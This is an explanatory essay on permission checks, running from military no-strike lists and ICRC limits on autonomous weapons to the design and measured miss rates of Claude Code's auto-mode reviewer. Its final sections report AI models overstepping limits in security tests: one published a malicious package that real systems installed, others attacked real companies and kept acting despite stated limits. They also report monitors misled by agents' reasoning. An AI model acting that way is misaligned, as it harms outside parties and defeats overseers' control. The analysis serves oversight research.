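An officer planning hundreds of strikes cannot investigate every building in a city, so armed forces still make lists. In the United States, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Instruction 3160.01, first issued in 2009, governs no-strike lists. These identify particular places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, embassies, schools and religious sites. Planners compare proposed targets with the list. A separate restricted target list contains lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, such as using a particular weapon or getting approval from a higher commander.

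A no-strike list is a denylist of places, but it does not determine their legal status. An unlisted hospital is still protected, and a listed building can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for fighting. The list records only what analysts knew when they last updated it, so checking it is much faster than applying the legal definition, but it can be wrong without anyone noticing.

That happened in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. An American bomber struck the Chinese embassy and killed three people. The intended target, a few hundred metres away, was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that dealt in military equipment. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in July 1999 that officers had used a badly flawed method to work out the agency's location from its street address. The check against protected sites should have caught the mistake, but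 none of the databases used for it had the embassy's correct location. Some records still listed the address the embassy had left in 1996.

The second check failed because the embassy itself was protected, but the database recorded that protection under an address. An agent's deny rule can fail in the same way if it blocks one folder and someone moves the passwords to another. A developer can search a computer for the moved file, but analysts have to track thousands of buildings in a country that may be hiding information from them.

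Better databases did not remove the problem. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review attributed the strike partly to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Sgourdou (2026), in HuffPost Greece, relays a CNN report that American personnel had ignored warnings about old information in the database.

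These accounts come from unnamed officials and the press, so how much each cause contributed remains uncertain. On 1 July, Frankel wrote in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) that the full story was still unknown. Twelve days later, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that members of Congress were pressing for the results. The review was still unreleased when Erfan wrote in September.

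If the reports are right, Minab also shows a weakness in the doubt rule. A school is one of the three examples in Article 52(3), and it would also be presumed protected under the revised American manual. But as Dinstein points out, the attacker must actually be in doubt. An outdated record can make a planner confident that a building is military, and the presumption then has no effect unless someone checks the record's age or heeds a warning that it is old.

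## Limiting autonomous weapons to certain kinds of target

An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile after someone activates it. That person can decide in advance only what kinds of object may trigger it. They can't check a particular target first, the way a planner who picks a building from a database can check the age of the record. The ICRC wants a treaty that would let autonomous weapons strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and never people.

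### How a target profile works

Most guns and bombs apply force at a place and time that a person has chosen. *Target profiles* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, contrasts these with weapons that apply force to whatever matches a target profile, a stored set of conditions for the sensor readings. The commander sets the area and period of operation, and the weapon applies force where and when its sensor readings meet those conditions.

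Landmines have very crude target profiles. A common type of anti-personnel mine contains a spring that sets off the charge under a weight of more than 10 kg. It was designed for use against soldiers, but most children weigh more than that. A child on foot would not set off an anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg, but a family car would. Other weapons respond to the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile.

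A profile can therefore fail in the same two ways as a permission gate. If it is too crude, the weapon strikes objects that nobody meant to attack. If it is very narrow, readings from a real target may not match it, and the target gets away. Article 36 notes that a crude profile needs stricter control over where people use the weapon. A profile based on engine heat might be acceptable where only armoured columns move, but on a road with civilian traffic it could cause many civilian deaths.

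According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Many are fixed in place, and most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that some types have existed for decades, including missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. But the ICRC sees armed forces moving towards a broader range of targets and situations, partly through loitering munitions, which can wait over an area until a target appears.

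### The argument from stable status

The ICRC published its case in October 2025 and later reissued it with a summary and editorial changes. The part about objects has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before they activate it.
2. At that point they don't know what will trigger a strike, or when, so they have to judge every strike the weapon might make.
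3. They can do this only if the legal status of the possible targets is likely to stay the same until the strike.
4. Status is fairly stable for objects that are military by nature, but not for objects that are military by use, purpose or location.
5. A treaty should therefore limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

The first premise depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that starts at activation, but acknowledges that lawyers disagree. It cites a 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

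For the fourth premise, the ICRC compares two weapons. One responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine, including its sonar pattern, shape and direction of travel, so a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other is meant for requisitioned utility trucks, and similar trucks full of civilians could easily trigger it. Objects that are military by purpose are no easier to specify, because the user would have to encode signs of what the enemy intends to do, and these vary too much for a general profile.

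The ICRC proposes banning all autonomous weapons that target people, whose status can change within seconds. A wounded soldier may be lying unconscious or gesturing incoherently, and a soldier who puts down a rifle to surrender may produce sensor readings much like those of one preparing to fire. States disagree even about the white flag, which Belgium and France regard as a sign of surrender and Canada and the United States as a request to negotiate. Swarms of such weapons could also leave no survivors, which might violate the rule against denying quarter.

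The history of landmines gives this ban some support. The 1996 protocol tried to make mines safer through fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active. The following year, most states decided these precautions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them, but did not ban anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC also points to the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used the weapons in battle. It thinks a ban on autonomous weapons against people would work best if states agreed on it before such weapons were developed.

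### Must a person judge every strike?

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the related idea of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who manage every detail. They would replace it with a form of command that many Western armies already use, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation, sets limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out, just as a captain who sends out a platoon does not approve each shot.

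The comparison is useful but leaves out a legal difference. The soldiers in the platoon have their own duty to check what they are shooting at. A weapon has no legal duties, so the people who planned and activated the attack remain responsible for whatever it fails to check. Hepworth and colleagues may well be right about how armies will organise their machines, but someone still needs to judge the possible strikes in advance.

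### Is stable status enough?

The ICRC argues both that a truck may return to civilian use before the strike and that a sensor may be unable to tell a military truck from a civilian one. Limiting how long the weapon operates helps with the first problem but not the second.

Suppose that half of the trucks an army has requisitioned return to civilian use every four hours. The share still in military use after *t* hours is

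(1/2)^(*t*/4)

After 12 hours only 12.5% of the trucks would still be carrying soldiers, but after half an hour about 92% still would. If changing status were the only problem, a short time limit might be enough. But suppose 10 requisitioned trucks share the area with 90 civilian trucks of the same model. A profile based on shape matches all 100, and if each is equally likely to trigger the weapon, nine strikes in ten will hit a civilian truck, however short the operation.

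The submarine case is much better. Suppose an area contains 2 enemy submarines and 50 merchant ships, and the profile matches 95% of enemy submarines and 0.1% of merchant ships. On average it would match 1.9 submarines and 0.05 merchant ships, so about 2.6% of the matches would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show that the by-nature rule works mainly because military equipment tends to look and sound different from civilian objects. The ICRC also makes this point, though it puts more weight on the stable status of such equipment.

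### When a tank is not a lawful target

Even objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, can lose their status as military objectives, because destroying them must also bring a military advantage. The ICRC acknowledges this and claims only that their contribution to the enemy's fighting is "less variable" than that of a hotel or a truck.

A tank's legal status can also change while its shape and heat signature stay the same. If its crew abandons it and the weapon user's side captures it, the tank no longer helps the enemy but still matches the target profile, so the weapon might kill its user's own troops. If the crew stops and tries to surrender from inside, the law protects them, but a sensor that responds to armour will probably not detect the attempt. Some armies also use armoured personnel carriers as ambulances, and a red cross painted on the side gives them legal protection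 without changing their radar signature.

The ban on targeting people would not prevent these cases, since the weapon is aimed at the vehicle. The cases weaken the fourth premise, because the status of a crewed vehicle in the middle of a battle may be much less stable than that of a parked radar. An incoming missile has no crew and can't surrender, so the argument supports missile defence very well. It supports hunting tanks less well, although the proposed rule permits both.

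### Lawful targets the rule would leave out

The by-nature rule also excludes some objects that an army may lawfully attack. Excluding hills and bridges matters little, because they do not move and a commander can aim an ordinary weapon at them. Vehicles are a bigger problem. Soldiers in Ukraine often travel in civilian vans and pickups, and fighters in Sudan mount guns on pickup trucks. A van full of soldiers is military only by use, so the rule would not allow an autonomous weapon to target that type of van.

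The armed pickup is a borderline case of the kind Hart described. It was built as a civilian vehicle, but with a heavy gun bolted to the back it is hard to regard as anything but a weapon. The ICRC's examples of typical military vehicles (tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships) don't settle whether an armed pickup counts as one, so a treaty would need to.

Leaving these vehicles out would still allow a soldier to identify the van and aim a guided missile at it. However, the enemy may jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, which is one reason armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. The rule would therefore create a real military disadvantage, which the ICRC accepts because the alternative is a profile that also matches civilians' vans.

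### Why the category is not enough

Even a strike on a military objective must not cause excessive harm to civilians. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know when it will strike, so if the target is a military radar on the roof of an apartment building, the user can't know how many people will be at home.

The ICRC would also limit the area and duration of use and the number of strikes, and would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. With a smaller area and a shorter period, fewer things can change after activation. Together, these limits would rule out nearly all use in cities.

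The limits also affect how a commander may calculate military advantage. The ICRC accepts that when several loitering munitions attack the radars of one air-defence system, the commander may consider each strike in light of the whole operation. But if a weapon patrols for a week and hits unrelated targets, the commander must justify each strike separately.

The law also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if they find that the target is not military or that civilians would suffer excessive harm, so a person must be able to watch the situation and switch the weapon off in time. Where this isn't feasible, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon. It also argues that a built-in safety device does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If an autonomous weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the attacker to use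 an available weapon that allows intervention.

These requirements partly duplicate one another. If an area of sea contains only enemy warships, it matters little how precise the target profile is. If a fishing boat enters the area, the profile has to exclude it, and if the profile fails, a supervisor may still stop the strike. The restriction on targets is therefore more useful as one of several safeguards than as proof that a strike will be lawful.

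### Those who think existing law is enough

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. The Russian delegation repeated this position in September at a preparatory meeting for a treaty conference. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegation saw no convincing case for further restrictions, argued that these weapons could significantly reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

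The United States sets out its policy in Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Lundgren and Wood still cited the 2023 update in November 2026. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature or forbid them to target people.

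Under the directive, a weapon's category does determine how much scrutiny it needs. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it. One exception covers supervised weapons that strike equipment, not people, to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden attacks. The kind of target therefore affects who reviews a weapon under the US approach, whereas under the ICRC's it would determine whether anyone may use the weapon at all.

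Some scholars also doubt that new restrictions are necessary. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, argued in 2013 that even a weapon unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers could be lawful in a place without civilians, such as a remote desert. This is a good reply to the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, but the ICRC does not make that claim. Schmitt's example also relies on the surroundings to prevent mistakes, much as the ICRC's limits on area and civilian presence do. Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, argued in 2023 that critics compare machines with an idealised human soldier, when real soldiers make errors out of fear, anger and exhaustion.

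Better sensing might also weaken the case for a category. Although it favours new rules, Article 36 notes that future target profiles could use earlier sensor readings or model parts of the context. A drone might watch soldiers climb into a van, follow the van and check that nobody had got out before it struck. The machine would then be making a contextual judgment, which could remove the recognition problem in the truck example.

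However, a more discerning system may be harder to predict. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose behaviour users can't understand, predict and explain, and it especially doubts machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation. Lundgren and Wood agree that a weapon able to change its own program in the field almost certainly could not pass the necessary tests. A model trained beforehand and then left unchanged avoids that problem, but its users may still not know why it classified a van as military.

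Neither the ICRC nor Russia gives error rates for machines or for human crews in the same situation. Good evidence that a system recognises soldiers' vans more reliably than people do would seriously weaken the argument for limiting target objects to those that are military by nature. It would weaken the argument for banning weapons that target people less, because the ICRC also objects to such weapons on ethical grounds and fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

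Part of the dispute is whether to write a rule or rely on a standard. The ICRC believes a rigorous legal review under existing law should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. It wants a treaty partly because states disagree about what that law requires, and a written restriction on targets would leave governments less room to interpret the law for themselves.

### The treaty talks

Most of the negotiation has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's 2023 report had already recommended limiting, where necessary, the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration and area of their operation.

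Under the provisional wording of 18 December in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also restrict the use of these weapons to "military objects". The ICRC cites this second measure as a restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the measure does not include the words "by nature", so someone could argue that a requisitioned truck is a military object too.

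The July 2026 draft dropped the restriction, and the ICRC complained about this the following month in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC proposed adding a requirement that "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature", and a separate ban on target profiles that represent people. Even without these additions, it considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

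On the last day of the September session, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record how the group understood its definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that commanders have identified, from a category of targets within which the weapon chooses what to strike. A weapon that chooses within a category still counts as autonomous, so limiting a weapon to enemy radars does not exempt it from whatever rules states eventually adopt.

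The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The ICRC's restriction on targets probably did not return in the final version, since Austria complained the next week that a few delegations had demanded late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and it opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaign groups accused leading countries of stalling.

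The convention's review conference in November was to make the next decision. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals from October. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, but the convention decides by consensus, so a large majority is not enough.

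The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The agreed wording lets supporters of a treaty keep working on one without committing Russia, the United States or Türkiye to accept it. For now, no treaty limits autonomous weapons in general to attacking objects that are military by nature, so states that want such a limit have to adopt it themselves.

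## Judging each action as it comes, by people and by models

Claude Code can stop and ask a person, unlike many autonomous weapons. In its manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user knows what the work is for, so in principle no one can better judge whether an action fits that purpose.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This does not by itself prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the agent's proposals if only 1% were harmful. Anthropic compares the figure with users' response to the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, 39% of which they reject. The contrast suggests that people do read plans, but neither rate measures how many dangerous commands they let through. Users may also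 reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while few care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic blames the number of decisions, which can reach hundreds a day and often interrupt other work.

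### The planted command

To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied.

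People refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The reviewing model in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table is derived from its figures.

| | Model blocked the command | Model allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had checked every command after the model did, the two together would have stopped only six more than the model alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the model blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Commands that get past the model therefore seem to be unusually hard for people to spot too, which makes a person a weaker second check than the overall figures suggest.

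The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed flat.

The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a threat to their own work. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command wiped the machine, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code. On the other hand, knowing that someone was watching could have made them more careful. The comparison with the model is more reliable because the testers and the model judged the same commands. But those commands were all dangerous, so a gate that refused everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the usual account of fatigue, though testers who had already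 clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less attentive from the start.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

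People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, and both percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then be seriously harmful, so the modes would be about equally dangerous. The result favours auto mode only if the systems flag sessions at similar rates in both modes.

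### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a fixed sequence of checks. As Anthropic's current documentation describes it, most actions pass through these steps:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, starting with deny rules. It sets aside very broad allow rules until the user leaves auto mode.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to certain protected files are an exception and go to the reviewing model.
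3. The reviewing model looks at whatever is left and answers with a single yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The quick answer in step 3 saves computation, because the model reasons at length only about the few actions it initially flags. If the model returns no usable verdict, the software blocks the action, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

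The first two steps are category permissions, and they decide most actions before any judgment takes place. Narrow allow rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that even these can let through a command with a destructive argument that the rule's author did not anticipate. Users can switch on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the model, but each command then has to wait for its decision.

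### What the reviewing model reads

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except for simple lookups) and the instruction file that the user wrote for the project. The software removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own justifications from the reviewer because the reviewer could believe a persuasive one, for instance that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It removes the tool results to protect the reviewer from prompt injection.

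This protection also deprives the reviewer of facts it needs. If the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The reviewer can also lack facts when it checks where a push is going. It treats a repository as private unless the address or name suggests otherwise or something else it can read shows that the repository is public. If the agent looks up the repository's visibility, the answer is a tool result, and Anthropic's documentation says that the review requests Claude Code itself sends leave out tool results.

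Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer different information. When the reviewer also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test of actions that went too far, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since restored some facts that the agent does not write itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the reviewer.

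### What counts as consent

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to address two kinds of failure that involve no attacker. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. A mistaken agent thinks something is its own when other people share it. Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases where one agent deleted branches (separate lines of work in a shared repository) after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

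To catch such cases, the reviewer has to decide what the user agreed to. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. A request to clean up some branches does not authorise deleting them in bulk, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Approval has to be specific too. A force push overwrites the history of a shared repository and can destroy colleagues' work. According to Anthropic, a user who writes "you can force-push" has not cleared the block, because the message doesn't name the branch. If the user names the branch, the block is cleared for one force push, and the next needs a new approval unless the user has given standing permission. Restrictions last longer than approvals. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying, the agent cannot lift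 the restriction by deciding that the review has happened.

This is more complicated when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts, while the reviewer can still see whether the user asked for it.

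These requirements resemble the rule that an attacker must presume a school is civilian. Both set a default for when the evidence is unclear, but someone still has to recognise that it is unclear.

### Denials that no judgment can override

Anthropic divides the reviewer's instructions into levels. "Hard deny" rules come first, and neither the user's wishes nor any exception can override them. "Soft deny" rules cover destructive actions such as force pushes. An exception on a list of allowed actions can override these rules, and so can a user who directly describes the exact action the agent is about to take.

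The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organisation can add its own hard denials, which its developers cannot remove. Developers can add exceptions that override the organisation's soft denials.

Even a hard denial depends on the model's judgment, because the rule is written in ordinary language and the model has to decide whether a particular upload falls under it. Nothing can override the rule once it applies, but the model can wrongly decide that it doesn't apply. A deny rule in the permission settings does not depend on the model's reading, but it stops only the commands that its author thought to list.

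The reviewer's instructions have grown into something like a rulebook. Anthropic described more than twenty default block rules when it introduced auto mode. The current documentation lists more than forty kinds of action that the reviewer blocks by default, including merging code changes that no person has approved and deleting files from a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name. Many entries look like responses to particular incidents. As in Kaplow's analysis, judging each case as it comes up has not removed the work of deciding common cases in advance.

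### Seeing the danger and misreading consent

Anthropic first measured a 17% miss rate for auto mode, using 52 actions that employees had refused at the time or that someone had flagged afterwards. The sample contains only overreach that somebody noticed, so the miss rate could be higher for subtler cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly recognised the force push or deletion as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the model took this to cover a force push that the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated that approval as a general permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

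The model did better when the decision depended less on what a user had meant. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. Artificial cases may be easier than real ones, but the difference fits Anthropic's explanation. Whether data is leaving the company is closer to a question of fact than whether a user consented, which requires interpreting an offhand remark.

Anthropic judges the 17% figure against how users would otherwise handle permissions. It calls auto mode a large improvement for people who would skip all permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. The tester study suggests that few people are that careful, but Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

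### Ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on cases where it is hardest to tell what the user has authorized. They wrote 128 instructions for four routine jobs: cancelling computing tasks, deleting stored files, deleting branches and restarting services. Each instruction had a clear aim, but its wording could leave unclear which items, or how many, the agent should act on. The researchers had a list of the items the user meant and the items to leave alone, and some names were nearly identical. In one case, the agent was supposed to cancel "job-dev-4812-a" and leave "job-dev-4812-s" running.

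The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user meant. The paper's totals imply the following split between exempt actions and those the model judged.

| How auto mode handled the action | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Authorised actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt, as an edit inside the project folder | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
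| Judged by the reviewing model | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Total | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 93 exempt actions, 36.8% of the total, never reached the model. The test environments kept their records of tasks and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the program that normally changes those records, it edited them directly, and auto mode approves such edits without review. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the most natural tool available, not trying to get around the gate.

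Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect and undo them later through version control, which stores earlier copies of each file. This reasoning works for source code, but less well for a file that controls a running system, because an edit may do damage before anyone reviews it. The category "edits inside the project folder" is over-inclusive in Schauer's sense, which for a permissive rule means that it allows cases its purpose does not justify. Anthropic's current documentation still exempts such edits, except those to protected files.

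However, the exemption explains only 51 of the 115 misses, and most of the problem lay in the model's judgment. If the model had reviewed the exempt edits and caught the same share of unauthorised actions as it did elsewhere, it would have stopped about 15 more, and the overall miss rate would have fallen only to about 70%. It would probably also have blocked about 13 of the 42 authorised edits.

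### Why the two sets of figures differ

The miss rates of 17% and 70% can both be accurate. Ji and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and attribute the difference to the cases, not to a flaw in Anthropic's method. Anthropic used 52 actions from ordinary work that someone had seen as overreach. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side so that a wrong action could look almost exactly like a right one.

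The information given to the reviewer also mattered more in their tests. A reviewer that sees only the user's vague request and a command to cancel "job-dev-4812-s" has little basis for a decision. A tool result may show whose job it is, but auto mode removes tool results from the reviewer's input.

The false-block rates, 0.4% in Anthropic's test and 31.9% in this one, differ for a similar reason. Most everyday tool calls don't resemble anything on the list of dangerous actions, but many of the harmless actions in the benchmark were of a type that could be dangerous, such as restarting a live service. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent sometimes tried restarting them one at a time, so a single disagreement could count more than once.

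Some of the results suggest that the reviewer responds more to how dangerous an action looks than to whether the user authorised it. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the task involved a single named target and 77.6% when it involved a wide selection, though differences between the four jobs explain part of that trend. The miss rate fell from 88.1% in low-impact settings to 74.7% in high-impact ones, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The reviewer was more cautious in high-impact settings but not much better at distinguishing authorised actions from unauthorised ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the model recognises danger but misjudges consent.

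The results come from running one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, once per instruction on artificial tasks in April 2026. Another model, Claude Opus, classified each action as authorised or not, and its classifications closely matched a human reviewer's on a sample of 50. Anthropic has changed auto mode since then, so the exact rates probably no longer hold.

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Anthropic tested people on ambiguous cases, where people might do better than they did in the tester study. The testers saw commands that anyone could recognise as dangerous from the text. A user who asks for a job to be cancelled knows which job they meant, and might notice the wrong name even when distracted. For a team whose agents work next to other people's jobs and files, the 70% is a more useful warning than the 17%. A fixed rule on cancelling jobs would not help such a team much either, unless someone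 wrote it for the particular job.

### When the agent judges for itself

If nobody else reviews an action, the only check left is the judgment of the agent taking it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

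In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. At one point the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it then wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

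Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with changed evidence. When it strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, with or without the stronger signs. When it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

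A reminder of the limits also lost its effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when an instruction to leave all other systems alone was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the instruction came three steps earlier. The testers' attention faded over dozens of prompts, but a few steps of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the effect of an explicit limit.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site and the name matched the fictional target. Further evidence that the company was real therefore did not change its actions, but evidence about permission did. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the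 remaining activity was reading. A direct message prohibiting access reduced the share to zero.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the internet. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model give up without penalty, the model abandoned the task in every rerun soon after its intended target became unavailable. Pressure to finish therefore seems to have distorted its judgment, which is the reason Trębacz and colleagues gave for using a separate reviewer. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, suggests the same. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end an impossible task, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

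In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been "arguably reasonably" misled. The company revised this reading in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. Later experiments still leave doubt about what the model believed, since Anthropic found only weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own account when it examined the model's internal workings.

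Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so their rates may overstate how often they would cause real harm.

### A second judge and a failed barrier

Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through auto mode's reviewing model to see whether a separate reviewer would have stopped them. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The reviewer's instructions allow the intended activities of a security exercise, and the research model's attack looked much like one. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 usually gave up the attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked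 again. Three blocks in a row would have brought in a person in a session with a user present, but in an unattended run there may be nobody to ask.

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which also reads the agent's reasoning, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. This strongly supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's own words from the reviewer. The research model's incident is evidence against that practice, since the monitor there raised an alert only because the model had written that it was causing harm.

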